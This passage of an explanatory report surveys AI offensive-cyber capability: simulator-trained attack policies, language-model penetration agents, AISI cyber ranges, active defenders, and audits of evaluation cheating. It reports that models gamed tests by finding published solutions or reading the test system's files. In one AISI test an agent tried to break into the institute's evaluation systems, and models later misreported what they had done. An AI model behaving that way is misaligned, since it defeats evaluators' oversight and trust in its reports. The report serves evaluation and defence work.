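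The trained policies took over both valuable machines in 90% to 100% of test runs. Random actions did so in 40%, 53% and 97% of runs on the three networks. Success on the easiest network therefore showed little, although the random attacker needed many more actions there. Schwartz then tested networks of 3 to 43 machines. Two versions deteriorated quickly beyond 18 machines, and the third did well up to 33. Longer training would probably have raised those limits. It matters more for a real attack that the software was given every machine's address and connections from the start, and that Schwartz trained a new policy for each network.

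CyberBattleSim, a simulator that Microsoft released two years later, hides more of the network. According to Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), the simulated attacker starts with one machine and discovers others by attacking or connecting to them. In one small network, the best strategy took about 20 actions, while people needed about 50 on their first try and a random attacker about 500. Some learning methods reached the human level after repeated play. In a separate test, a policy trained on a network of 4 machines also did well on one of 10, though both networks had the same structure. The simulator runs no real attack code, which Microsoft described as a safeguard because nobody could apply the trained software directly to a real system.

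### Why learned policies transfer badly

A policy can score well by memorising the network it trained on. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) notes that researchers most often train and test a policy on exactly the same problem. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) found that most earlier studies also let the policy see the full state of the network. The study made the task harder by generating a new network of 5 to 8 machines for every attempt. The policy did best when given a running record of its past observations, and learned up to four times faster than with other approaches. Such a record can partly replace a belief because it keeps what earlier scans revealed.

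Larger networks remain difficult. In *NASimJax*, Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) tested two standard learning methods on newly generated networks of 40 machines. One solved about 37% of them and the other about 15%, and the researchers considered neither policy meaningful. Memory and a better choice of training networks raised the success rate, in one case to about 72%. The simulator doesn't model detection or a defender's response, so all of these rates are for attacks on unmonitored networks.

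Moving a policy to another simulator shows how much it depends on details of the one it was trained in. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained a policy that won 99.1% of attempts in its own simulator. When they translated its observations and actions into the terms of a similar simulator, it won 47.4%. In CyberBattleSim, which differs more, a policy with this kind of translation won no attempts, because the same position in its input had a different meaning. When the researchers added a program that learned to match the two simulators' observations, the policy won all 20 attempts. So some of the failure comes from how a simulator describes a network, which researchers can correct.

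There is much less evidence that these policies transfer to real machines. Saika and colleagues compared their policies with one running on an emulator, which uses virtual machines and real software. The transferred policies chose a similar mix of actions, but this doesn't show that the actions would have worked. They leave direct tests on the emulator to future work and expect several obstacles: an exploit may not match the installed version of a program, its result may arrive late or only indirectly, and a service may respond differently from one attempt to the next.

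Research on automated defence has the same gap. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) found that most studies using these simulators never test their software outside them. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) describes two possible causes. The simulator may reproduce the network and the people on it badly, which a more faithful copy would fix. The researchers may also have modelled the task badly, for example by rewarding the wrong result, and a more faithful copy would not fix that.

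Training on real machines instead would be very slow. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that real exploits take minutes, while simulated ones take milliseconds. At one minute per action, a million actions in sequence would take almost two years. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues used a billion simulated steps for their 40-machine networks. Anyone who wanted to misuse a policy trained in simulation would therefore still have to connect it to real tools and make it handle their output. Language-model agents avoid part of that work because they can read the output as text.

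## How do language-model agents choose their steps, and where do they fail?

A language-model agent chooses each step by adding to a running text that begins with a prompt setting out the goal, the available tools and any limits on what the agent may do. The model writes a proposed step, and ordinary software passes it to a tool, such as a scanner, and adds the tool's output to the text. The model then processes the updated text and proposes another step. This loop continues until the agent reports success, gives up or reaches its step limit.

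*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) calls this text a scratchpad. Like the belief in a POMDP, it carries earlier results forward, but it usually contains no probabilities, and nothing forces the model to take those results into account. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the surrounding software often has to shorten or drop older material. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the output of a single tool exceeded this limit and the session crashed.

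### What agents gain and lose compared with planners

Unlike a classical planner, an agent needs no hand-built model of the network, so it can act on information nobody prepared for it. For example, if it opens a maintenance note saying backups now go to a different server, it can treat that server as a possible route.

In exchange, the agent loses a classical planner's guarantee of finding a valid sequence of actions if one exists in its model (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*). An agent may miss a path even when its own text contains all the information needed to find it, and it can't establish that the path it takes is the best one. For a defender who uses an agent as a tester, this means that a failed attempt doesn't rule out a path, whereas a planner's failure would show that its model contains none.

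Wang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 120 deliberately vulnerable systems. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it got further than all the earlier systems they evaluated, but it did not follow a consistent plan. It sometimes downloaded an exploit and then dropped it to pursue an unrelated target, and it scanned a machine thoroughly in one session but only partly in another. When the researchers repeated tasks three times, about a quarter of the tasks had at least one failed attempt.

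The same researchers built CHECKMATE, which pairs a classical planner with a language model. On 20 tasks that both systems could solve, CHECKMATE took less than half the time and money. They attribute the savings to the planner, since an agent working alone has to write out its plans and reasoning as text.

### Which stage fails?

Most tests record only whether an agent succeeded, and He and colleagues warn that such scores can't distinguish real reasoning from a good fit with the test. The scores also don't show where a failed run went wrong. An agent that never finds a weakness gets the same score as one that finds one but can't exploit it.

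*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divided an attack on a website into six stages and built 346 tasks from 12 scenarios. It scored nine models on the last five stages, since fixed tools handled the first, collecting information about the target. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, so all are well behind the best models of late 2026. For each task, the model received the experts' answer from the previous stage, so early mistakes did not affect later scores.

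| Stage | What the model had to do | What the score measures | Average |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Gathering | Find weaknesses that may affect the target | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Filtering | Discard weaknesses that don't apply | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.55 |
| Attack decisions | Rank what to exploit next | Agreement with the experts' ranking | 0.25 |
| Exploit generation | Write an exploit | Share that had the intended effect | 0.26 |
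| Exploit revision | Correct an exploit that doesn't run | Share that then ran | 0.60 |

Overlap is the number of weaknesses on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a model lists eight weaknesses, the experts list six and four appear on both, the score is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The score for attack decisions multiplies the correlation between the two rankings by the overlap between their top choices. With a correlation of 0.8 and an overlap of one half, the score would also be 0.4. An average of 0.25 is poor, since ranking weaknesses by their standard severity ratings, without a language model, scored 0.245. Given how the scores are calculated, though, 0.25 doesn't mean that the models chose correctly a quarter of the time.

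The models mostly judged each weakness separately and overlooked which one had to come first. In one scenario, the experts saw that an attacker had to log in before exploiting a second flaw, but GPT-4o missed the connection. When the researchers supplied the correct aim of each step, the average score for attack decisions doubled to 0.50. In the filtering stage, about half the mistakes came from misreading version numbers. Models could wrongly place version 5.0.20 outside the range 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written with inequality signs, but get it right when the range was written in words.

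Yang and colleagues then ran the stages in sequence with GPT-4o, which completed 31% of its attacks. Giving it the experts' list of weaknesses raised this to 50%. Adding their filtering raised it to 53%, and adding their attack decisions raised it to 67%. Yang and colleagues call attack decisions a major bottleneck, though the largest gain came from the list of weaknesses. A third of the attacks still failed with all three stages corrected, because the model also had to write working exploits.

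In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used newer models and split the work into identifying a flaw and exploiting it. An agent first had to identify the known flaw in a web application. If it failed, the researchers told it which flaw to exploit. They used Gemini 3 Pro and 50 targets to test five agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a language model run penetration-testing tools by itself. They also repeated the test after giving the agents a library of exploit templates already known to work.

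| Condition | Identified the flaw alone | Exploited the flaw, with the answer supplied if needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| No library | 48–58% | 48–66% |
| With the library | 84–90% | 62–90% |

The paper's summary compares up to 90% success at exploiting flaws with about 50% at finding them. These figures were measured under different conditions, and the 90% comes from the best framework with the library. Without the library, agents that knew the right flaw failed to exploit it on at least a third of the targets. Testing the two stages separately did reveal some hidden ability, since in 51 cases an agent missed a flaw but exploited it once told what it was.

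A library of working exploits can exist only for known flaws, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how agents would do against a zero-day. All nine models tested in *PentestEval* failed on its one zero-day.

### Does a separate planner help?

Many systems use one copy of a language model to plan and another to carry out the attack. The planner writes its plan in ordinary language and offers none of the guarantees of a classical planner. Bouchari and colleagues tested this division of work on 30 capture-the-flag challenges, in which an attacker proves success by finding a hidden string called a flag. They ran three versions of their own agent on GPT-5, three times per challenge, with a limit of 50 steps.

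| Version | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Successful runs, of 90 | Average cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One model working alone | 19 | 12 | 45 | $0.90 |
| With a second copy checking each step | 19 | 14 | 50 | $0.64 |
| With a planner and a checker | 19 | 16 | 53 | $0.59 |

The planner made the agent more consistent and cheaper to run, but it did not help the agent solve any new challenges, and runs took nearly three times as long as with one model alone. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, trying each challenge once, also solved 19. The extra consistency would help a company that wants dependable tests more than an attacker who can try again, unless failed attempts alert the defender.

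The planner identified the right flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the agent solved 19 of those, a much higher success rate after identification than in the study by Yu and colleagues. This may be partly because Yu and colleagues used known flaws in existing software, which can require very exact exploits. Peng and colleagues saw the same difficulty with one such flaw. In 17 of 30 runs, their agent identified it correctly but could not produce a working exploit.

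Some of the 11 failures had little to do with judgement. Three challenges required a web browser, which the agents didn't have, and another required several actions at once. In others, the flaw was in how the application was meant to be used, but the agents kept looking for standard technical faults. The models can also do better than 19 out of 30. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that their own system, also using Opus 4.5, completed up to 91% of the full set of 104 challenges from which these 30 came.

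### How runs go wrong

Deng and colleagues sorted 200 failed runs by cause. The runs came from five earlier systems using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. In 42% of the runs, the agent lacked a tool or some piece of knowledge, or used a tool wrongly. In the other 58%, the agent failed to plan or to keep track of the attack, and better tools did not fix these failures. Their share rose with the length of the attack, from about a third of failures on web challenges of one to three steps to 79% on a test network where attacks took five to ten.

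The most common failure of this kind was losing earlier findings, which happened in 18% of all runs. For example, an agent would find a password but no longer have it when it needed to log in. Peng and colleagues, who reviewed more than 1,500 logs by hand, considered poor memory handling the main reason many frameworks failed. Most of their runs used DeepSeek V3.2. One framework passed on only the ten latest messages, and its agent repeated work it had already done. Another let its agent take notes. The agent did so often, but it read them back in only two of the logged runs. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) reports that an agent lost track of which machine it was working on and searched its own machine for the flag.

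Agents also spend a lot of effort on poor routes. Committing to a route too early accounted for 16% of the failures that Deng and colleagues studied. Another 12% came from exploring without ever acting on the findings, or from balancing exploration and action badly in some other way. They attribute both problems to the agents' inability to judge whether a route will take three steps or thirty. The shortest-path methods for known networks avoid this problem because every link has a length, but an agent in an unfamiliar network doesn't know the lengths.

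In one of Bouchari and colleagues' runs, the agent had found a way past a website's filter by step 31 of 50. It then dropped that route and spent much of the remaining run searching the site's image files for a flag. *MazeRunner* (2026) has a separate category for runs like this, in which an agent finds a workable route and then abandons it.

The third recurring problem is that agents invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, at least six of the 13 specialised frameworks submitted a false flag. On one challenge, several decoded a string from the home page, got something that looked like a flag and stopped. Sometimes the software around the model was at fault, as when it treated a placeholder in the model's text as the real answer. *Staying on the Attack Path* describes the opposite error, in which an agent that had already gained control of its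 target concluded that it had failed and took a detour that roughly doubled the length of the run.

A false report of success mostly wastes an attacker's time, because someone can check whether the stolen records are real. But a person or another program has to do that checking.

### What have newer models changed?

Some researchers replaced the model and kept the rest of the system the same.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
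|---|---|---|
| 30 web challenges, one model working alone (Bouchari and colleagues) | GPT-4.1: 9 solved | GPT-5: 19 solved |
| 104 web challenges, five systems (Deng and colleagues) | GPT-4o: 27–39% | GPT-5: 40–49% |
| One challenge that required combining two flaws, three simple frameworks (Peng and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3.2: none succeeded | Claude Opus 4.6: all three succeeded |

The improvement on the two-flaw challenge is notable because the models in *PentestEval* were bad at linking one weakness to another. With DeepSeek V3.2, only 5 of 30 runs across all the frameworks had completed the chain. In 11 others, the agent found both flaws but did not combine them.

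The five systems that Deng and colleagues compared also performed more alike as the model improved. They conclude that much of the earlier engineering compensated for temporary weaknesses in the models, such as small context windows and poor knowledge of security tools. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that two general-purpose coding agents with short prompts outscored most of the specialised frameworks. More of the ability now seems to come from the model itself, so someone who wants to misuse it has less to build.

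Changing the model doesn't always help, however. In one framework that Yu and colleagues tested, replacing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5 lowered the success rate from 77% to 64%.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of PentestGPT on three public practice machines. The older version ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and a person typed its commands but made no choices. It solved the easiest machine every time but never finished the other two, where it completed about half of the steps. The newer version ran by itself on Claude Opus 4.8 and solved all three machines in every trial. The researchers say they can't isolate a cause, because the model, the software and the degree of autonomy all changed together. They ran one to five trials per condition, and the models may have seen published solutions during training.

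The study's most useful finding is that neither version did better when given a record of what the agent had already explored. With Opus 4.8, the agent never repeated an earlier search task, so the record had nothing to correct. Forgetting did occur in one of the older version's three stalled runs, but in all three the agent also kept trying variations of a failed approach after finding information that pointed to a way forward.

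Agents may therefore still choose poor routes even when forgetting is no longer a problem. Lovelace and colleagues also made three exploratory runs with Claude Opus 5 on a machine that required a longer attack. All three reached their limit of 60 decisions without gaining full control. The agent used nearly all of its tasks to examine and test the same two services in increasing detail. In two runs it never attempted an exploit, and in the third it made four attempts, none of which got it in.

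Invented facts have also persisted across several models. Peng and colleagues found that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 in one framework and an agent using GPT-5.2 in another both accepted the same false flag that had misled DeepSeek V3.2. The newest models in any of these studies are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than either and may make these mistakes less often.

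## How far do AI agents get in controlled tests?

A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one skill on one system, but a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. To test whole intrusions, evaluators use simulated networks called cyber ranges. The people who build a range know what is on every machine, so they can measure how far an agent gets, and no real company is at risk if it succeeds.

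The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI models, has built a series of increasingly difficult ranges. Before April 2026, no model had completed all 32 steps of its corporate network range. By December, two models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they completed.

### The Last Ones

The 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company with weak defences. The agent starts with access to the network and must exploit a chain of planted weaknesses to take control of the whole network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each attempt had a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The last two rows below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*,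 published in April 2026.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 |

Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same number of steps, about six for Opus 4.6. If that continued, the model would need roughly 40 billion tokens to average all 32 steps. AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off, but it tested no budget above 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed about six more steps than Opus 4.6 without a larger budget, about the same gain as Opus 4.6 got from ten times the tokens. An attacker who only has an older model can still buy more tokens, which AISI points out takes no particular technical skill.

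Step counts overstate how much of the work a partial run completes. The best run in the seven-model comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. That averages about 16 minutes for each completed step and about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. Even if the two versions of Mythos were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

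Progress on industrial systems came later. The seven-model comparison included a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, where the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and no run got past the third. Mythos Preview also failed on the institute's industrial range, Cooling Tower, in April. But it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test was a poor measure of its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

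AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. Neither test range had defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. An intruder in a real company might have to work much more slowly to avoid notice, or might lose access before finishing.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026, the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which has no planted route. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and the American security company SpecterOps spent five months building and securing it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on each machine that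 looks for malicious activity.

The agents had to gain administrative control of the research section. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they started without login details and received only the objective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
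|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, at roughly $2.30 per million. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects to news coverage that compared those five hours with the five months people had spent on the range. It argues that people spent those months building the test, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take to pass it.

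Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this network. If the true success rate were 78%, a run of twelve would happen only about 5% of the time. Reliability also lowers an attacker's expected cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts needs more than three attempts per success on average, and each failure may alert the defender.

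AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer. It was also surprised to see the agents form hypotheses about the protected services, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. An agent that works out new steps avoids the main limit of classical planners and exploit libraries, which offer only what someone has put into them. The long runs probably helped as well. Half of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took more than 15 hours, while the Claude Opus 5 agents that Lovelace and colleagues tested had to stop after 60 decisions.

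The change from no successes to all successes may reflect a gradual improvement, because small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long attack. In a hypothetical attack of 20 steps, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes in about 12% of runs. At 99% per step, it finishes in about 82%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures are only a guide. A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, found a smaller difference between two of the same models. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on a set of multi-step attack scenarios and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%.

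Irregular also asked the models to find unknown flaws (zero-days) in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, the hardest group. So a model that beat Zero Energy in every completed run still failed most of the challenges above Easy.

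### How realistic was Zero Energy?

The Zero Energy agents were supposed to break in through the company's outward-facing machines, but a network misconfiguration let them reach protected internal services directly. Thesis9 reports that AISI treats the runs as starting from an assumed compromise, as if the attacker already had a foothold. The results are therefore good evidence about lateral movement and gaining higher privileges, but weak evidence about initial access. The next version of the range will separately test starts from outside and inside the network.

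The network also had no security team. Its protective software could block actions automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or cut off a compromised machine. A well-staffed company would have a lot of time to notice an attack during a 15-hour run. Many small companies have nobody watching at night, so the test may be closer to reality for them.

Other differences could have made the attack easier or harder. The agents were probably helped by the machines' lack of security updates from September 2026 onwards, and by the absence of a Windows feature that helps protect login credentials, which was turned off because it did not work well in the simulation. Zero Energy was smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users, old equipment or cloud services, so the agents had less to search but also fewer careless mistakes to exploit. For comparison, *Comparing AI Agents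 to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used a live university network of about 8,000 machines.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public could not expect the same help from the released versions. The results are more useful for judging what someone could do with an equally capable model without safeguards. AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance might improve them. It says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

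Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that the consultancy Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Adding a cheap piece of software closed the gap between the models. Better models have made some elaborate frameworks unnecessary, but the software around a weaker model can still determine whether it succeeds. Failure in one configuration is therefore a poor reason to call a model safe.

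### Longer chains and larger networks

Expert-built ranges are expensive, so most evaluators have only a few, and a model may happen to suit one of them. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) used AI agents to build ranges automatically. The agents first attacked 239 vulnerable systems one at a time and recorded what access each attack needed and what access it gave. A program then linked systems into chains of three, in which each attack gave the access needed for the next. The researchers kept a range only if an agent with instructions could complete the whole chain. The result, RangeBench, has 1,148 ranges covering 287 different chains.

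The researchers then tested four models without those instructions. Each attempt had a limit of one hour and 300 turns. In the main test, the agents received a map of the network, the names of the known flaws in their targets, and any login details they needed.

| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Finished, once past the first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
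| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that between a quarter and almost half of the attacks that got in failed later, but those attacks still had two machines to take. Kimi K3 took the first machine in 74% of runs, and the second and third each in 87% of the runs that reached them. The other three models also did better, on average, on the later machines than on the first. Part of the reason may be that runs on the hardest ranges had already failed. Even so, there is no sign in these figures that agents get worse with each machine, and overall success falls because each extra machine is another chance to fail.

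The time limit probably accounts for some of the failures too. On the largest networks, the median run lasted about 57 minutes for Kimi K3 and about an hour or slightly longer for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so many runs must have neared or hit the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours for Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Luna often ended its runs early, with a median of 27 minutes. The researchers counted refusals as failures, so Luna's score may partly reflect its safeguards.

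Larger networks slowed the agents more than they stopped them. When the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50, Kimi K3's success rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2%. The four models made 51–74% more tool calls and took 71–84% longer because they explored machines unrelated to the attack path. In a company that monitors its network, this extra activity would give defenders more chances to spot the intruder.

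The information given to the models made the greatest difference. With only an address and an objective, Kimi K3 completed 15.4% of the ranges. A map of the network raised that to 20.1%, and also providing the flaws and login details raised it to 55.7%. An attacker who steals a network diagram may therefore gain less than one who steals a vulnerability report. However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the named flaws and how much from the login details, and some of the flaws may already have been in the models' training data.

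### What an active defender changes

AISI's ranges and RangeBench stay the same unless the attacker changes something. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study that also involved human participants, recommends adding active defenders to such tests. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added a second language-model agent that could tighten the machines' security settings, watch for intrusions and respond while the attacker worked.

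Without a defender, the attacking agent fully solved a five-flag practice lab in 77 minutes and captured 52% of the flags in a larger lab with 15 machines. On eight scenarios from MHBench, an open-source set of test networks, it captured 67 of 164 flags. It also took full control of professional exercises with more than 20 machines.

The researchers then repeated some scenarios with a defender.

| Scenario | Without a defender | With the frontier model defending |
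|---|---|---|
| Two MHBench networks, 6 and 30 machines | All flags captured | No flags captured, with the best defensive set-up |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines taken | None taken |
| Enterprise exercise | 11 of 13 machines taken | 45% fewer taken, and three times more slowly |

These effects are large, but they combine two kinds of defence. The defending agent can close a weakness before the attacker reaches it, or it can detect an intruder and drive it out. In the military exercise, protections that were already in place helped to sustain the defence. The defenders also had advantages that a security team may lack. In one set-up, a single agent had full administrative access to every machine and could change all of them at once. A real company has to consider whether such changes will interrupt people's work.

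A smaller model, alias2-mini, captured no flags as an attacker on MHBench but matched Claude Opus 4.6 there as a defender. In the enterprise exercise, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace the stolen credentials and locked itself out. Despite the early detection, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such ranges will stay difficult as AI improves, because attackers and defenders can use the same models. This would hold in a test where both sides receive the same upgrade, but in practice an attacker may adopt a new model months before a hospital or small company does. Most of the researchers work for a security company or the firm that supplied the professional exercises, so they have a commercial interest in AI defence. The work dates from April 2026, and the models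 that later beat Zero Energy might do better against the same defenders.

### Measuring attacks in human hours

Scores from different tests are hard to compare, because 60% on one may be easier than 20% on another. A time horizon puts them on a common scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. An evaluator collects tasks of many lengths, records the model's successes and failures, and fits a curve such as

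p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For example, if h is two hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* applies this method to five sets of tasks, ranging from single commands that take a person less than a minute to capture-the-flag challenges that take many hours. The very short tasks are included because older models fail almost everything else, which would leave no curve to fit. The horizon doubled about every five months, a rate that would multiply it by about five in a year. The estimate predates the models that solved Zero Energy.

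This measure depends on accurate figures for how long tasks take human experts. AISI put The Last Ones at 14 expert hours in one publication and 20 in another. At a doubling time of five months, that difference equals about two and a half months of progress. Human completion time is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model, because the model's training data may include a published flaw that an expert would have to look up.

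Results on the ranges don't translate directly into a time horizon. The later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, which might suggest a horizon of at least 14 to 20 hours, but a single undefended network with a planted route can't represent all attacks of that length. Zero Energy is even less useful, because a model that never fails a task gives no information about where its success rate drops to one half. The 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra took are also the agent's running time, not the time a person would need. As models improve, evaluators need longer tasks, and paying experts to attempt them becomes expensive.

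### How much of a score comes from cheating?

An agent can also capture a flag without carrying out the attack, for instance by finding a published solution online. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode measured how often this happens. They gave 22 models internet access and ran them on 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, a widely used collection of past competition puzzles. One AI model reviewed every transcript, a second program searched for suspicious patterns, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

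When agents were not told to avoid cheating, 78 of their 210 successful attempts (37.1%) involved it. All but one of the models cheated at least once. The average score was 41.5%, but it falls to 26.1% if successes that involved cheating are counted as failures. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges but cheated on eight of them. The most common method by far was searching the web for solutions, and some agents also looked for the answer in the test system's own files.

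The researchers then repeated the challenges with two kinds of warning.

| Instruction | Successes that involved cheating | Challenges solved cleanly |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Told to solve the challenge legitimately | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Told that cheating meant automatic failure | 5.9% | 34.4% |

The higher clean scores suggest that models had cheated on some challenges they could solve legitimately. Without a warning, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 challenges cleanly and cheated on 11 others. When told to work legitimately, it solved 20 and cheated on none. On average, models could solve about 36% of the challenges without cheating, so the original 41.5% is less inflated than it first appears. The audit also counted searching for a solution as cheating even if the agent didn't find one, so some of the 78 tainted successes may not have depended on that search. Each model attempted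 each challenge once under each instruction, and the researchers warn that differences of four challenges or fewer could be due to chance.

Whether this behaviour deserves the name depends on the rules. In the first condition, nobody had told the agents to avoid published solutions, and a real attacker would have no reason to avoid them. But published solutions exist only for problems that somebody has already solved, so a score that depends on them is a poor guide to how well an agent would attack an unfamiliar network or exploit a zero-day.

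Explicit rules against cheating reduce it but do not end it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to break the rules of the institute's cyber tests at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In earlier tests by Dreadnode, which gave no warning against cheating, the same model tried to cheat on 56.5% of challenges. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and suspects that differences in training matter more.

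In one AISI test that was impossible to solve because of a fault, the agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models.

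The problem is worst for public challenges and practice machines whose solutions are online, especially when the agent can search the web and nobody reads the transcripts. Many published scores for language-model agents come from such tests. Anthropic, for example, reported near-perfect results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench and called the test saturated, but it did not report checking those results for cheating. In the audit, the same model solved 17 of the 23 medium challenges without cheating under the strictest warning, which is still a strong result. Some agents in the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* experiments also retrieved published solutions, a risk that is greater in the practice labs than in the private exercises.

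Tests on new, private networks are much less prone to this problem. The Zero Energy agents had no internet access, no solution was available beforehand, and AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. The agents did benefit from the builders' configuration mistake, but an attacker on a real network might also benefit, since administrators make similar mistakes.

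## How much does AI help a person who wants to attack?

Tests of agents working alone measure what the software can do. People who want to misuse AI usually have other resources, such as search engines, existing hacking tools and their own skill, so the risk depends on what AI adds. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better a person does with AI than with those resources alone.

Measuring uplift, or how much AI helps, requires a comparison group of similar people who attempt the same task without AI. If 40% of people with a chatbot break into a test machine, the chatbot could account for all of those successes or none of them, depending on how many people would have succeeded without it. The unit also matters, because an increase in the success rate from 5% to 10% can be described as a gain of five percentage points or as a doubling. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled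 Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats "uplift study" as a colloquial label because the term doesn't specify how the study works, what it measures, or whether AI helped or hurt.

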